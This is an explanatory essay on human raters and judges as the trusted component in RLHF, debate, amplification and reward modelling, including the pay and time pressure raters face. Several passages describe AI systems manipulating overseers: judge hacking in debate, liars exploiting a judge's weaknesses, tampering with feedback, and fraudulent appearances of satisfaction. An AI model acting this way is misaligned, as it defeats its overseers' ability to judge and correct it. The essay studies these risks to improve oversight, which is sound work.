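# Human overseers as the trusted component in AI alignment schemes

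## What job does the human do in an alignment scheme?

AI alignment means getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Developers therefore need information about what people intend, and they usually get it from a person who judges what a system has produced. Anyone whose judgment steers or checks an AI system in this way is an overseer. Raters are overseers who compare or score outputs to produce training data, and judges are overseers who decide which of two AI systems has won an argument. AI systems now do much of the oversight work themselves, but Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) still write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight "bottoms out in human judgement".

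Some tasks don't need a human to judge the result. In Go, for example, a computer can work out who won. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call this an algorithmic training signal. They distinguish tasks that have one from tasks where a human must supply the signal, and from tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy, which one person can neither do nor judge. Four common schemes for tasks without an algorithmic signal are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling. The last three are forms of scalable oversight, which are methods meant to let people supervise systems whose work they could not check unaided.

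### One question, four schemes

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to judge whether a one-page summary of a hundred-page research report is accurate. An overseer could read one such report in full, but not the thousands that training requires, and some will be from fields the overseer does not know.

Under RLHF, the model writes two answers to a question and a rater picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then train the first model by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues got this method to work on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and spent three to five seconds on each pair. People judged less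 than 1% of what the system did, and the reward model scored the rest.

The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The predicted chance that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)),

which is the logic of chess ratings: equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of two points means odds of about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula contains no term for whether the summary is in fact accurate. Human judgment enters at the comparison, and all that the reward carries about what makes a good answer comes from there. If raters skim, the model earns its reward for answers that look careful. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes the point in general form: that 2026 paper holds that on open-ended tasks which are hard to supervise, human approval does not indicate correctness.

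Debate helps the overseer with that problem by having a second copy of the model challenge the first. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that the two copies each state an answer and then take turns making short statements to a human judge. For example, one might say that the summary is accurate. The other replies that its fourth sentence claims a benefit for all patients, and shows the judge a table on page 61 where the benefit appears only in patients under fifty. The first may answer that page 70 extends the finding to everyone, and they continue until neither has anything useful to add. The judge, who has read perhaps three of the hundred pages, then picks the winner. That verdict determines the debaters' rewards, which are zero-sum.

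The debate scheme depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. If the claim holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth, and they are free to agree. Human judgment shapes both the verdict and the written instructions that tell the judge what should count as winning. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expect a reward model trained on judges' past verdicts to decide most debates. After training, the debating model can answer the question without a debate. Researchers are still testing the idea with people and weaker AI models as judges, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

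In amplification, the overseer breaks a question into smaller ones and gives them to copies of the model, which do not compete with each other. To check a summary of a paper, for example, the overseer might ask which figures the summary states, what the results section reports for the first of them, and whether the two agree. After several rounds, the overseer combines the answers and concludes that the summary is accurate except for sentence four. The model is then trained to produce in one step the answer that the overseer and the copies reached together. As the model improves, the overseer and the copies reach better answers, which are used to train the model further. At the start the model answers at random, so the overseer is in effect working alone on questions simple enough for one person. The questions at the bottom of a breakdown, which are small enough to put directly to a person,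 are called leaf questions.

In iterated amplification, the human chooses the subquestions and decides what the answers add up to. A second model learns to imitate both decisions and then does most of the splitting and combining. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the process has no external measure of a good answer; the objective is "implicit" in how the human coordinates copies of the model. Their experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding distances in a network, and used a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. The method learned all five from tens of thousands of example breakdowns, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. The researchers say the experiments give no evidence on whether people can break down real tasks. In a variant described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), the human-and-model team also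 inspects the model at intervals as it changes.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, in which models trained in one round of RLHF help people give feedback in the next. The developer begins with narrow helpers whose work a person can rate unaided. If the main model's task is to write summaries, one helper might check whether a number in the summary matches the table it came from, and another might list findings that the summary leaves out. The rater then uses the helpers' reports when comparing the main model's answers. The main model can in turn help people rate something harder. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which each manager only has to evaluate the people directly below them.

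The overseer rates the helpers, rates the main model with their assistance, and decides how to divide the evaluation. That division has to be complete, because if no helper looks for omissions, nothing stops the main model from approving summaries that drop the most important caveat. Leike and colleagues leave open whether a helper's small mistakes grow into larger ones further up the chain. Shi and colleagues showed raters three candidate answers from a model, each with a short rationale. On the questions that the model got wrong on its own, committees of three raters were right 36.7% of the time without the candidates and 20.6% of the time with them. The comparison is observational, so it does not prove that the assistance caused the drop, but it is what one would expect if human overseers passed on the helpers' errors instead of catching them.

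### The human as trusted component

In computer security, calling part of a system "trusted" means that the system depends on it. Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering* follows the US National Security Agency (NSA) in defining a trusted component as one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component as one that won't fail. In Anderson's example, an NSA employee who sells secret keys to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy.

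The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *trusted computing base (TCB)* as all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a system's security policy. Engineers try to keep this base small because they have to examine all of it. The definition doesn't include people, but Anderson counts staff and users as part of the system and considers neglect of the human components one of the largest causes of security failure.

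An overseer is the trusted component if the overseer's failure would void the scheme's guarantees and nothing else in the scheme checks the overseer. In RLHF, developers do test the reward model, and the 2017 team held back some of the comparisons for this. But those comparisons came from the same raters, so a good result shows only that the reward model agrees with those raters. The team also had an outside check, because its robot tasks and games had real scores that the researchers hid from the system. Research summaries have no such score, which is why the developer hired raters.

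In debate, nobody checks the human judge, although the debaters check each other. Irving and colleagues propose testing the reward model by showing it and a human the same debate, using the human's judgment as the standard. In amplification, the model trained to imitate the overseer copies bad choices as faithfully as good ones. Recursive reward modelling comes closest to an exception because one agent can criticise how another has divided up an evaluation, although the critic was also trained on the overseer's ratings. Leike and colleagues also suggest scoring the division by later real-world outcomes. Where that is possible, the human's judgment is no longer final, but the outcomes of a research summary might take years to appear.

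A developer can also check raters from outside, for instance by slipping in questions with known answers. Someone has to know those answers. Shi and colleagues accepted a dataset into their test suite only if at least 90% of its labels were accurate and experts or curated answer keys backed them. Such checks are useful, but they move part of the trust from the rater to whoever wrote the answer key.

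### People outside the training loop

People also keep a role when an AI system does the rating. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, point out that people still help train the AI raters and judge how well they perform. In constitutional AI, where a model rates outputs against written principles, people write the principles. For the research summary, someone must decide whether leaving out a caveat counts as an inaccuracy. If the rubric doesn't cover this, every rating based on it may have the same gap.

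In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute find human judgment at every stage of the process, from selecting training data to auditing AI systems and supervising them at work. They consider these judgments strikingly under-examined. Supervision at work often means approving the actions of an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps. For example, a person may have to click "approve" before an agent emails a summary to four thousand doctors. A rating error in training can affect every answer the model later gives, while a wrong approval affects one action, though some actions are hard to undo.

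Approvals can also be used in training as evidence of what users like. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that if the people approving are worn down or inattentive, training on their approvals will reward the conditions that made their oversight poor. It proposes auditing approval signals against independent measures of oversight quality.

### Four ways an overseer can fail

An overseer can make random or systematic errors, be manipulated by the system they are judging, or have bad values or intent. Any of these four problems can lead to the same wrong verdict on the same summary, but they call for different remedies.

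A rater who misreads a table or clicks the wrong button makes a random error. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such errors in their 2017 experiments by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, however obvious the choice. Random errors fall in both directions, so they roughly cancel out over many judgments. For example, if three raters each err independently one time in five, their majority vote is wrong about one time in ten.

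Collecting more judgments does not remove systematic errors, which recur in the same direction on the same kind of question. If a teacher gives long essays higher marks, a second marker with the same habit won't correct the bias. Similarly, raters might check what a summary states but never look for what it omits, and adding more raters who do the same would not expose a misleading omission. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists some known distortions: irrelevant alternatives shift people's preferences, a number seen earlier skews their estimates, and they stop searching once an option seems good enough. To correct a systematic error, designers need to find its direction, then change the instructions or the evidence overseers see, or add overseers who err differently.

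Voting still leaves many errors. In tests by Shi and colleagues, unassisted committees of three raters were right on 62.5% of safety-relevant items, compared with 65.3% for the AI model. The researchers chose tasks that models find hard, so the committees' score may not reflect their accuracy in everyday oversight. It also does not measure how much of the remaining error the raters shared.

A used-car dealer who knows that buyers look at the paint and ignore the chassis can choose cars to exploit this, so an error rate measured on ordinary sales no longer predicts how often buyers will go wrong. An AI system can manipulate an overseer in the same way, even without planning to, because training strengthens whatever earned high ratings. Christiano and colleagues warn that a system trained to maximise reported user satisfaction may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate its users. In a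 debate, judge hacking means winning by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of by being right. The remedy has to work against a system that exploits the overseer's weaknesses. It might be evidence that the system did not select, or a rival with a reason to expose the manipulation. Irving and colleagues rely on a rival, and also keep each statement short so that a debater has little room to manipulate the judge.

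An overseer may know the right answer and still give the wrong one, like a restaurant inspector who sees mice but takes a bribe and signs the certificate. Better training would not fix this. An overseer who owns shares in a drug company may likewise pass an overly favourable summary of its product. Bad values need not involve dishonesty, since a rater may sincerely believe that findings which embarrass his own side should be left out. (Leike and colleagues deliberately set aside the question of whose values a system should follow.) The remedies for bad intent are institutional. They include careful selection, audits, and separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. Anderson's example is a bank that requires two managers to authorise any transaction over $1,000,000. The rule protects the bank against one dishonest manager, but not against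 a forged invoice that both managers believe is real.

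## What do the main proposals assume about the human?

An overseer who avoided all four failures would be competent, honest, hard to manipulate and well-meaning. The main schemes' inventors wrote a good deal about competence, less about manipulation and values, and almost nothing about honesty. In the table, "unstated" means that a scheme needs the quality but its inventors did not state it as an assumption.

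| Proposal | Competence | Honesty | Resistance to manipulation | Good values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning, Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Stated: choices follow a hidden reward, apart from random slips | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| Debate, Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Stated: error-free in the theorem, an open question for real people | Unstated | Stated: short statements and a rival should protect the judge | Stated as an open question |
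| Amplification, Christiano and colleagues, 2018 | Stated: a person can get more from several copies of a model than from one | Unstated | Unstated | Implicit: the model learns the person's value judgments |
| Reward modelling, Leike and colleagues, 2018 | Stated: judging results is easier than producing them | Unstated | Partly stated: they list tampering with feedback as a risk | Openly set aside |

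### Raters and users

The 2017 work on preference learning by Christiano and colleagues gives the most exact description of a rater. They start with an ideal rater, who always prefers the clip with the higher total reward, then relax this assumption with the scoring formula and the 10% chance of a random answer described earlier. If the formula gives clip 1 a probability p of being preferred, the rater chooses it with probability 0.9p + 0.05, so they pick even an obviously better clip only 95% of the time.

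This model assumes that every mistake a rater makes is noise around the right answer. If a rater likes fast-moving robots whether or not they are doing the task, the model cannot count that preference as an error, so it treats speed as part of the goal.

Christiano and colleagues measured how much human error reduced performance by comparing real raters with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true score. On the simulated robots, human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except on one task where they were more useful because the raters had instructions to prefer a robot that stood upright. On most of the Atari games, human answers did about as well as the program's or slightly worse. The researchers suggest that labelling errors, disagreement between contractors and the contractors' uneven pace may explain the weaker results. In the game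 Q*bert, the system trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

So people given one or two sentences of instruction were competent enough for most of these tasks. But nobody gained from a wrong answer, and a two-second clip of a walking robot leaves little room for persuasion. The team also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no score to check against, and the researchers both gave the feedback and judged the result.

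Leike and colleagues state two assumptions behind reward modelling: that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. They concede that the second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it, but they expect it to hold again if the user also asks for an explanation. The user must then be able to tell a sound explanation from a merely persuasive one.

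They explicitly limit themselves to one AI system and one user, and set aside whose values the system should follow, how to combine different users' preferences, and when the system should disobey. They think the method works under any ethical outlook, given enough feedback. They warn that a system might interfere with the feedback that trains its reward model, and suggest protecting that feedback along with the software and hardware. They also question whether people can judge debates accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuading and deceiving. A rater who relies on reports from helper models has the same problem.

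### Judges and coordinators

The best-known argument for debate is a theorem, and it replaces the human with an algorithm. Irving and colleagues call the algorithm H. It reads a question and a finished debate and answers yes or no, within a time that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the length of the question. Working alone, H can settle only questions that it can compute for itself. If one debater may show it an answer, it can settle any question whose answers it can check. If two debaters take turns, the result for a question q is

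∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …).

The first debater has a winning strategy if they can choose an opening statement, and then answer whatever the opponent replies at each turn, so that the human judge, H, says yes at the end. With enough turns and perfect play, this kind of debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

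Counting prime numbers shows how little the judge has to do. Alice states how many primes there are below a billion and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half in two. After about thirty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract, and to check whether that number is prime.

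A judge who got the final check in a debate wrong could let a dishonest debater win, even if the debate had gone well until then. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that the judges in their theorem are "limited but free of error". The theorem also lets the mathematician choose a judge to suit the problem, but developers have to work with the people they can hire.

In the rest of their paper, they are much more doubtful about people than the theorem would suggest. They discuss belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already agrees with its conclusion. They imagine a judge who can follow any three statements in a row but not a debate of a hundred. They suspect that debate works if the judge's ability is above some threshold, and say that only experiments can show whether people reach it. They find it easy to believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs, but doubt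 that it works for hard moral questions, where a judge may start from a mistaken moral feeling and refuse to give it up.

The one formal experiment in "AI safety via debate" had no human judge, but it shows how a judge's errors change when a debater tries to exploit them. The judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. Debate removed most of the judge's errors, but the lies that still succeeded clustered on 8 and 9, whereas the mistakes with random pixels were scattered across the digits. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The researchers attributed this to a rule that debaters could reveal only inked pixels, which kept the honest side from pointing to a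 blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

Irving and colleagues worry that their safeguards against manipulation, short statements and an opposing debater, may not be enough. If debaters stay honest only because they have never tried being dishonest, one large departure from honesty might go uncorrected.

Amplification instead requires the human to coordinate several copies of a model. Christiano and colleagues' key assumption is that a person can do this well enough for the copies together to outperform a single copy. The improvement can be small, since even a 10% gain from ten copies gives the model something to learn from. They support the assumption by noting that human organisations often outperform individuals, and they add that copies of a model are easier to manage than employees because they have no office politics or conflicting preferences.

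If training goes well, the final model in Christiano and colleagues' proposal approximates "an exponentially large team of copies" of the human overseer. People in an ordinary organisation notice and want different things, but this team would repeat one person's blind spots at every level. The copies would also share that person's values. In the proposal's example of comparing two designs for a public transit system, someone has to decide which risks are acceptable and how to weigh costs against benefits. Christiano and colleagues hope that the model will learn such value judgments from the human, but they do not ask whether the judgments are good.

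### How far researchers examined the human

Voudouris and colleagues' complaint that alignment researchers have hardly examined human judgment is only partly fair. The debate proposal had already suggested remedies for weak judges, which were to take majority votes, give better judges more weight, change the instructions, avoid questions that people judge badly, and train the judges. A year later, Irving and Askell (2019) turned that list into a research programme in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They argued that much of the uncertainty about alignment is uncertainty about people, and that only experiments can reduce it. Because the AI systems of the time could not debate in ordinary language, Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. Each experiment would test whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge.

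Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust once someone points out the bias may reach better answers than he could alone, but a judge who enjoys hearing his bias confirmed will train the debaters to confirm it. This would produce a threshold in judge quality, as Irving and colleagues suspected. Irving and Askell call the idea an intuition, however, and warn that the threshold may vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. Majority voting also has a threshold. It helps when independent judges are each right more than half the time, but if three judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time. Real judges may not be independent, and according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, even human researchers share biases.

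Irving and Askell also ran a few informal debates on theoretical computer science. In one, a layperson who was present throughout chose the liar because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding, so didn't correct it. In the next debate the judge could ask questions, and everyone who judged it, including people who only read the transcript, picked the honest side. Two informal debates prove little, but the first shows that a sincere judge can decide against an honest expert because of a simple misunderstanding.

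Experiments with human debaters tend to err in a dangerous direction, by making a scheme that does not work look as if it does. Irving and Askell worry most about this kind of mistake. Judges need to do well against the best possible debaters, but human debaters may lie badly or reluctantly. An honest debater's win over a poor liar is little evidence that judges would reach the right answer when an AI system lies skillfully.

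Some of the experiments Irving and Askell asked for were later run. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that Barnes and Christiano held human debates in 2020 over physics questions with counterintuitive answers, and that Parrish and colleagues tested debates of one or two turns in 2022. Those short debates did not make judges significantly more accurate. The research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also draws on Irving and Askell. One of its questions is whether training should give more weight to raters who express more confidence. The agenda describes scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones "where human judgment can be relied upon". This is meant to leave the person with less to get right, but the scheme still depends on that person's judgment.

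By 2026 the tone had become more urgent. Shi and colleagues write that the human at the end of the chain is "fast becoming the weak link", partly because people make mistakes under time pressure. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision:

- judgment that is biased and changes with context
- values that differ between people and that people dispute
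- limited attention, and limits on how much anyone can review
- limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise
- checks that only an expert can carry out

Four of these five items concern what people can do, and the one on values concerns what they want. None of them covers a judge who knows the right verdict but gives the wrong one.

### An aligned AI with an unsafe user

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, argues that even if researchers removed all five bottlenecks and built an AI system that did exactly what its user wanted, the result could still be unsafe because the user may be unsafe. He compares people to machine learning models, which typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs like those in their training data. People's moral judgment also formed under familiar conditions, and a powerful AI system could take them far outside those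 conditions by offering choices that nobody has faced before or by giving one person unprecedented power. A system that searches for whatever its user likes best may also find things that appeal to the user only because of a flaw in the user's judgment.

For example, a government minister might ask a faithful assistant for the most convincing case for each of ten policies. The assistant doesn't lie, but it picks the arguments that work on this minister from thousands of possible ones. He becomes certain about policies he would have rejected if he had seen a less selective set of arguments.

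Debate needs a judge who can follow the arguments and who wants the right answer. A judge might instead want to finish early, hide his confusion from colleagues, or help his political party. The debaters then learn to serve that motive, even if the judge is perfectly able to follow the arguments.

One defence of assuming a safe user is that researchers can solve alignment for that case first and deal with unsafe users later. This order makes sense because a method that fails with an ideal user is unlikely to succeed with a real one. Leike and colleagues in effect follow it by limiting themselves to one system and one user. It works best for separable problems, such as whose preferences should count. It works poorly for manipulation, because training adapts the system to the judge it has. In the digit experiment, the liar's best strategy depended on the particular classifier's weaknesses,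 and a judge without them would have led to a different strategy. A proof for an ideal judge therefore can't be extended to a real one by adding a few corrections at the end.

Christiano defends his approach by excluding moral error from the definition of alignment. He calls an AI system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. If the person wants something terrible, an aligned system may produce a terrible outcome, but he does not count this as a failure of alignment. This definition usefully lets engineers work on the system without first settling ethics. It also means that "aligned" no longer implies "safe", and anyone who offers a guarantee of alignment should say so. Irving and Askell instead define human values roughly as whatever leads people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection", which makes some moral error part of the alignment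 problem again.

Christiano's definition also works best when what the person wants does not depend on the system. In a workshop proposal, Voudouris and colleagues observe that current approaches treat the human as a fixed target, and they ask how dealing with AI systems changes people's values. A defender of the definition can answer that an aligned assistant would avoid manipulating the minister because he does not want to be manipulated. But the assistant would have to tell manipulation from fair persuasion, and it may be unable to if it learns from his approval, because he approves of both.

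Another defence is that it is reasonable to assume the judge seeks the truth. Developers choose the judges, and people who judge debates about the safety of an AI system have a strong reason to want the right answer. This is plausible for a small team of researchers. Irving and Askell, however, could not rule out that aligning a very advanced system would take thousands or tens of thousands of people and millions of short interactions. Most of those people would be hired for the job and have no special stake in the result. The assumption is also weaker when the judge could be harmed by the truth, as an employee might be if their verdict could delay the company's main product. And the layperson who chose the liar in the computer science debate was, as far as anyone could tell, seeking the truth. A developer who relies on this defence should at least say who the judges are, who pays them, and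 what they would lose by giving an unwelcome verdict.

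## Who does the judging when frontier models are trained?

AI companies publish little about their raters, so most of the evidence comes from journalists, unions and the firms that supply the workers. The unions' and suppliers' accounts tend to be biased in opposite directions, because unhappy workers are more likely to answer a union's survey and suppliers advertise their most impressive recruits.

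### From forty contractors to a labour market

In 2022, OpenAI relied on about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. By 2026, about 30,000 professionals a week were working through Mercor, a firm that recruits people to produce training data, according to company figures reported in The Verge (Dzieza, 2026). Its rival Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 graduates. Nobody outside the companies knows the total. A union organiser estimates that Google alone may use as many as 12,000 people across seven to ten contracting firms (Fraizer, 2025, *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*).

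Generalist raters at outsourcing companies such as Telus and Hitachi's GlobalLogic grade and compare answers on almost any subject. Others do piecework on online platforms such as Scale AI's Outlier. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes an Outlier worker in India who compared pairs of answers, the basic task in RLHF.

A newer group consists of bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing as firms that recruit them. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) adds underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Many of these professionals write rubrics, checklists of what a good answer must contain. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?*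 (2026) compares writing them to designing the bar exam. AI companies want rubrics for work a computer can't check, such as a financial analysis.

Rubrics increase the effect of one person's mistake. A rater who misreads a pair of answers adds one bad comparison to the training data. If a lawyer writes a rubric for legal advice and forgets to ask whether the cited cases are still valid, any answer scored with it can cite invalid cases without losing points.

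AI companies' own staff decide what data to buy and write the guidelines, and some also rate answers. Users contribute when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. They know what they wanted, but someone who asks about a drug dose usually can't tell whether the answer is right. Contractors also read users' conversations. Four people who did this for Meta said they often saw users' personal data (Smith, 2025).

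Pay varies widely. The lowest figures come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, and from Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*. The highest is an advertised rate in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Business Insider reported figures in between, which Mercor's chief executive gave for his own firm and its rivals.

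| Work | Hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US data workers, 2025 | $15 (median) | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Generalist raters for Google at GlobalLogic, 2025 | $17.47 (average) | Alphabet Workers Union |
| "Super raters" for Google at GlobalLogic, usually with advanced degrees | $21.85 (average) | Alphabet Workers Union |
| Scale AI and Surge AI, according to Mercor's chief executive | about $30 | Business Insider |
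| Mercor, according to its chief executive | $95 (average) | Business Insider |
| Lawyers, October 2026 | $400 (advertised) | PYMNTS |

An advertised rate doesn't show how many hours of work a lawyer actually gets. At the lower end, 66% of the surveyed workers spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they earned anything for time without tasks.

Low pay affects how fast people work and how long they stay, though it does not by itself make someone a bad judge. The surveyed workers had been with their employer for a median of one year. GlobalLogic had about 1,800 raters in January 2025 and about 1,400 by late May, after laying off hundreds. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour, then offered them the same work at $16. When a trained group leaves, its replacements have to learn the standard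 and may learn it differently.

Mercor told Dzieza that its work is project-based and can stop at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job. Google told Fraizer that GlobalLogic's raters are Hitachi's employees and that Hitachi is responsible for their conditions. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

### One rating, from guideline to reward model

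Suppose a model has written two answers about treating a rare heart condition, one correct but plainly written and the other fluent but with a wrong dose. Several people can change what the reward model learns from this pair.

The AI company writes the guideline that contractors follow when they judge a model's responses. Until late 2024, Google told the contractors who assessed its Gemini model to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to review. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* reports that Google then reversed the rule, requiring contractors to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the relevant knowledge. One contractor objected that skipping had let someone with more expertise take the question.

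The data firm then chooses the raters, trains them and sets their pace. According to Dzieza, AI companies often change a request after seeing how the first batch of data affects their model. If the new version takes longer, the data firm has underestimated its costs, so it cuts pay or presses raters to work faster. The raters see only the new deadline and often don't know which AI company the work is for.

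A reviewer with the power to correct a rating may know less than the rater who gave it. A former Outlier worker with business expertise told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their work. The worker said managers often preferred that workers raise their average by doing more tasks rather than appeal, because appeals took too much effort. GlobalLogic's raters complained in their letter that colleagues were turning down reviewing roles because the roles lacked financial incentives.

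Engineers at the AI company decide which ratings to keep and fit the reward model to them. An invented example shows how much the skipping rule can matter at this stage. Suppose 100 raters see the two answers about the heart condition. Thirty of them know cardiology, and 27 of those choose the correct answer. The other seventy can judge only the writing, and 56 of them choose the fluent answer. If the seventy skip the question, the correct answer wins 90% of the votes. Under the scoring formula for RLHF, the gap between the two rewards is the logarithm of the odds, so the correct answer scores higher by

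ln(27/3) ≈ 2.2 points.

If all 100 must answer, the correct answer gets 27 + 14 = 41 votes and the fluent one gets 59. The gap becomes

ln(41/59) ≈ −0.4 points,

so the reward model now prefers the wrong dose, although nobody changed their mind. The engineers could prevent this by discarding ratings that came with a note about missing expertise, but the formula has no place for such notes.

Google responded to criticism of the new rule by saying that contractors' ratings do not directly affect its algorithms, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. Even if Google uses the ratings only to measure how well Gemini works, inaccurate ratings can still do harm, because a company that wrongly believes its model gives good cardiology answers has no reason to improve them.

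### Knowledge and time

The judge in the debate theorem can always check the last step of an argument. In the survey of US data workers, only 13% said they never got tasks for which they lacked adequate training, and 46% said they got such tasks at least several times a week. The survey included content moderators and search raters, and the organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, so the percentages may differ for people who rate frontier models. One GlobalLogic worker described an accuracy target of 97% and instructions that did not cover the range of answers the worker had to rate.

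Hiring experts helps only if they are given questions in their field. A worker with a doctorate told the survey's organisers that the company had sought biology experts, then gave them the same tasks as everyone else. If such a worker judged a debate outside their field, they might follow every step of the argument and still get the final check wrong, and the dishonest debater would win. In amplification, whoever answers a leaf question needs less expertise, but the person who divides a cardiology question into parts must know enough cardiology to tell which parts matter.

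In the theorem, the judge also has enough time to read the whole debate. Fortune (2023) reported that contractors checking answers from Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini, had as little as three minutes for some tasks. The subjects included medication doses and state laws. In the 2025 survey, a contractor on Google projects described spending all day on fact-checks of five minutes each. A Telus worker said they could earn only five minutes' pay for reviewing a YouTube video that might last three hours. About 69% of respondents had to meet official time estimates, and more than half of those said the estimates were often too short for accurate work.

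A person can read perhaps 1,200 words in five minutes, with no time left to check them. If judges had to decide long debates at that speed, debaters would learn to put their most persuasive claims where a hurried judge looks first. An honest debater who needed ten minutes to expose an error would lose. In recursive reward modelling, a rushed rater would save time by trusting the helper models' reports, so the helpers' mistakes would pass into the next round of training.

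Experts who write rubrics get hours per task, at least at first. But nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said demands grew and deadlines shrank as projects went on. One retail expert's target time fell from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half.

### Incentives and the use of AI

All the main schemes need honest overseers, but many raters earn money only when someone accepts their work. On one Outlier project, workers had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if it didn't. This gave them a reason to present doubtful misbehavior as real and discouraged them from reporting that a model held up well, which its developer would want to know.

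Raters often have to guess what counts as acceptable. In the survey, 86% of respondents said the standards for staying in good standing were somewhat or very unclear. The safest course is then to predict what the reviewer wants. RLHF would treat those predictions as the rater's own preferences, and the model would learn to produce what raters think reviewers want. Debate has the same weakness if judges' pay depends on agreeing with other judges. An honest debater might convince a judge who still votes for the other side because he expects his colleagues to.

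Time pressure also tempts people to let AI do the work. The retail expert's task was to write requests that AI models would fail. When her target time fell, she turned off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to write a request that they couldn't answer. She then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded artificial and, if so, make it sound more human.

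Data firms forbid AI-written work because they are selling human expertise, and their employees told Dzieza that they constantly struggle to screen it out. Mercor's monitoring software tracks working time to the second, but workers can switch it off, and some do so to keep working unpaid after passing the target time.

Checks have failed on a larger scale too. Futurism describes internal documents from a Scale AI project that was supposed to use experts to train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a GPT model, and often still got paid. Neither case shows how common the practice is among raters today, and workers have good reason to hide it.

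If a rater asks a chatbot which of two answers is better, the developer receives the chatbot's preference labelled as a human's. Majority voting also becomes less effective, because it corrects only independent errors. If three raters all copy a chatbot that is wrong one time in five, their majority is also wrong one time in five. In amplification, someone who passes leaf questions to a chatbot removes the human judgment that the rest of the answer depends on. Developers can test an AI judge if they know they are using one, but they have no reason to do so if they believe the judge is human.

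### Independence and reflection

Some employers have limited how raters talk to each other. In early 2025, GlobalLogic banned the use of its social channels during working hours, two weeks after union members circulated a survey about pay and conditions. It later told content moderators not to ask each other too many questions. When Mercor restarted its video-tagging project at lower pay, it removed the channels for support and help, along with workers' ability to message each other directly. These limits might seem to make raters more independent by preventing them from copying each other.

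These raters still share a guideline, and if it is ambiguous, many may misread it in the same way. A rater who notices the problem has trouble warning the others. Those who misread it may never ask the question that would have corrected their mistake, just as the layperson who chose the liar in Irving and Askell's informal debate never did.

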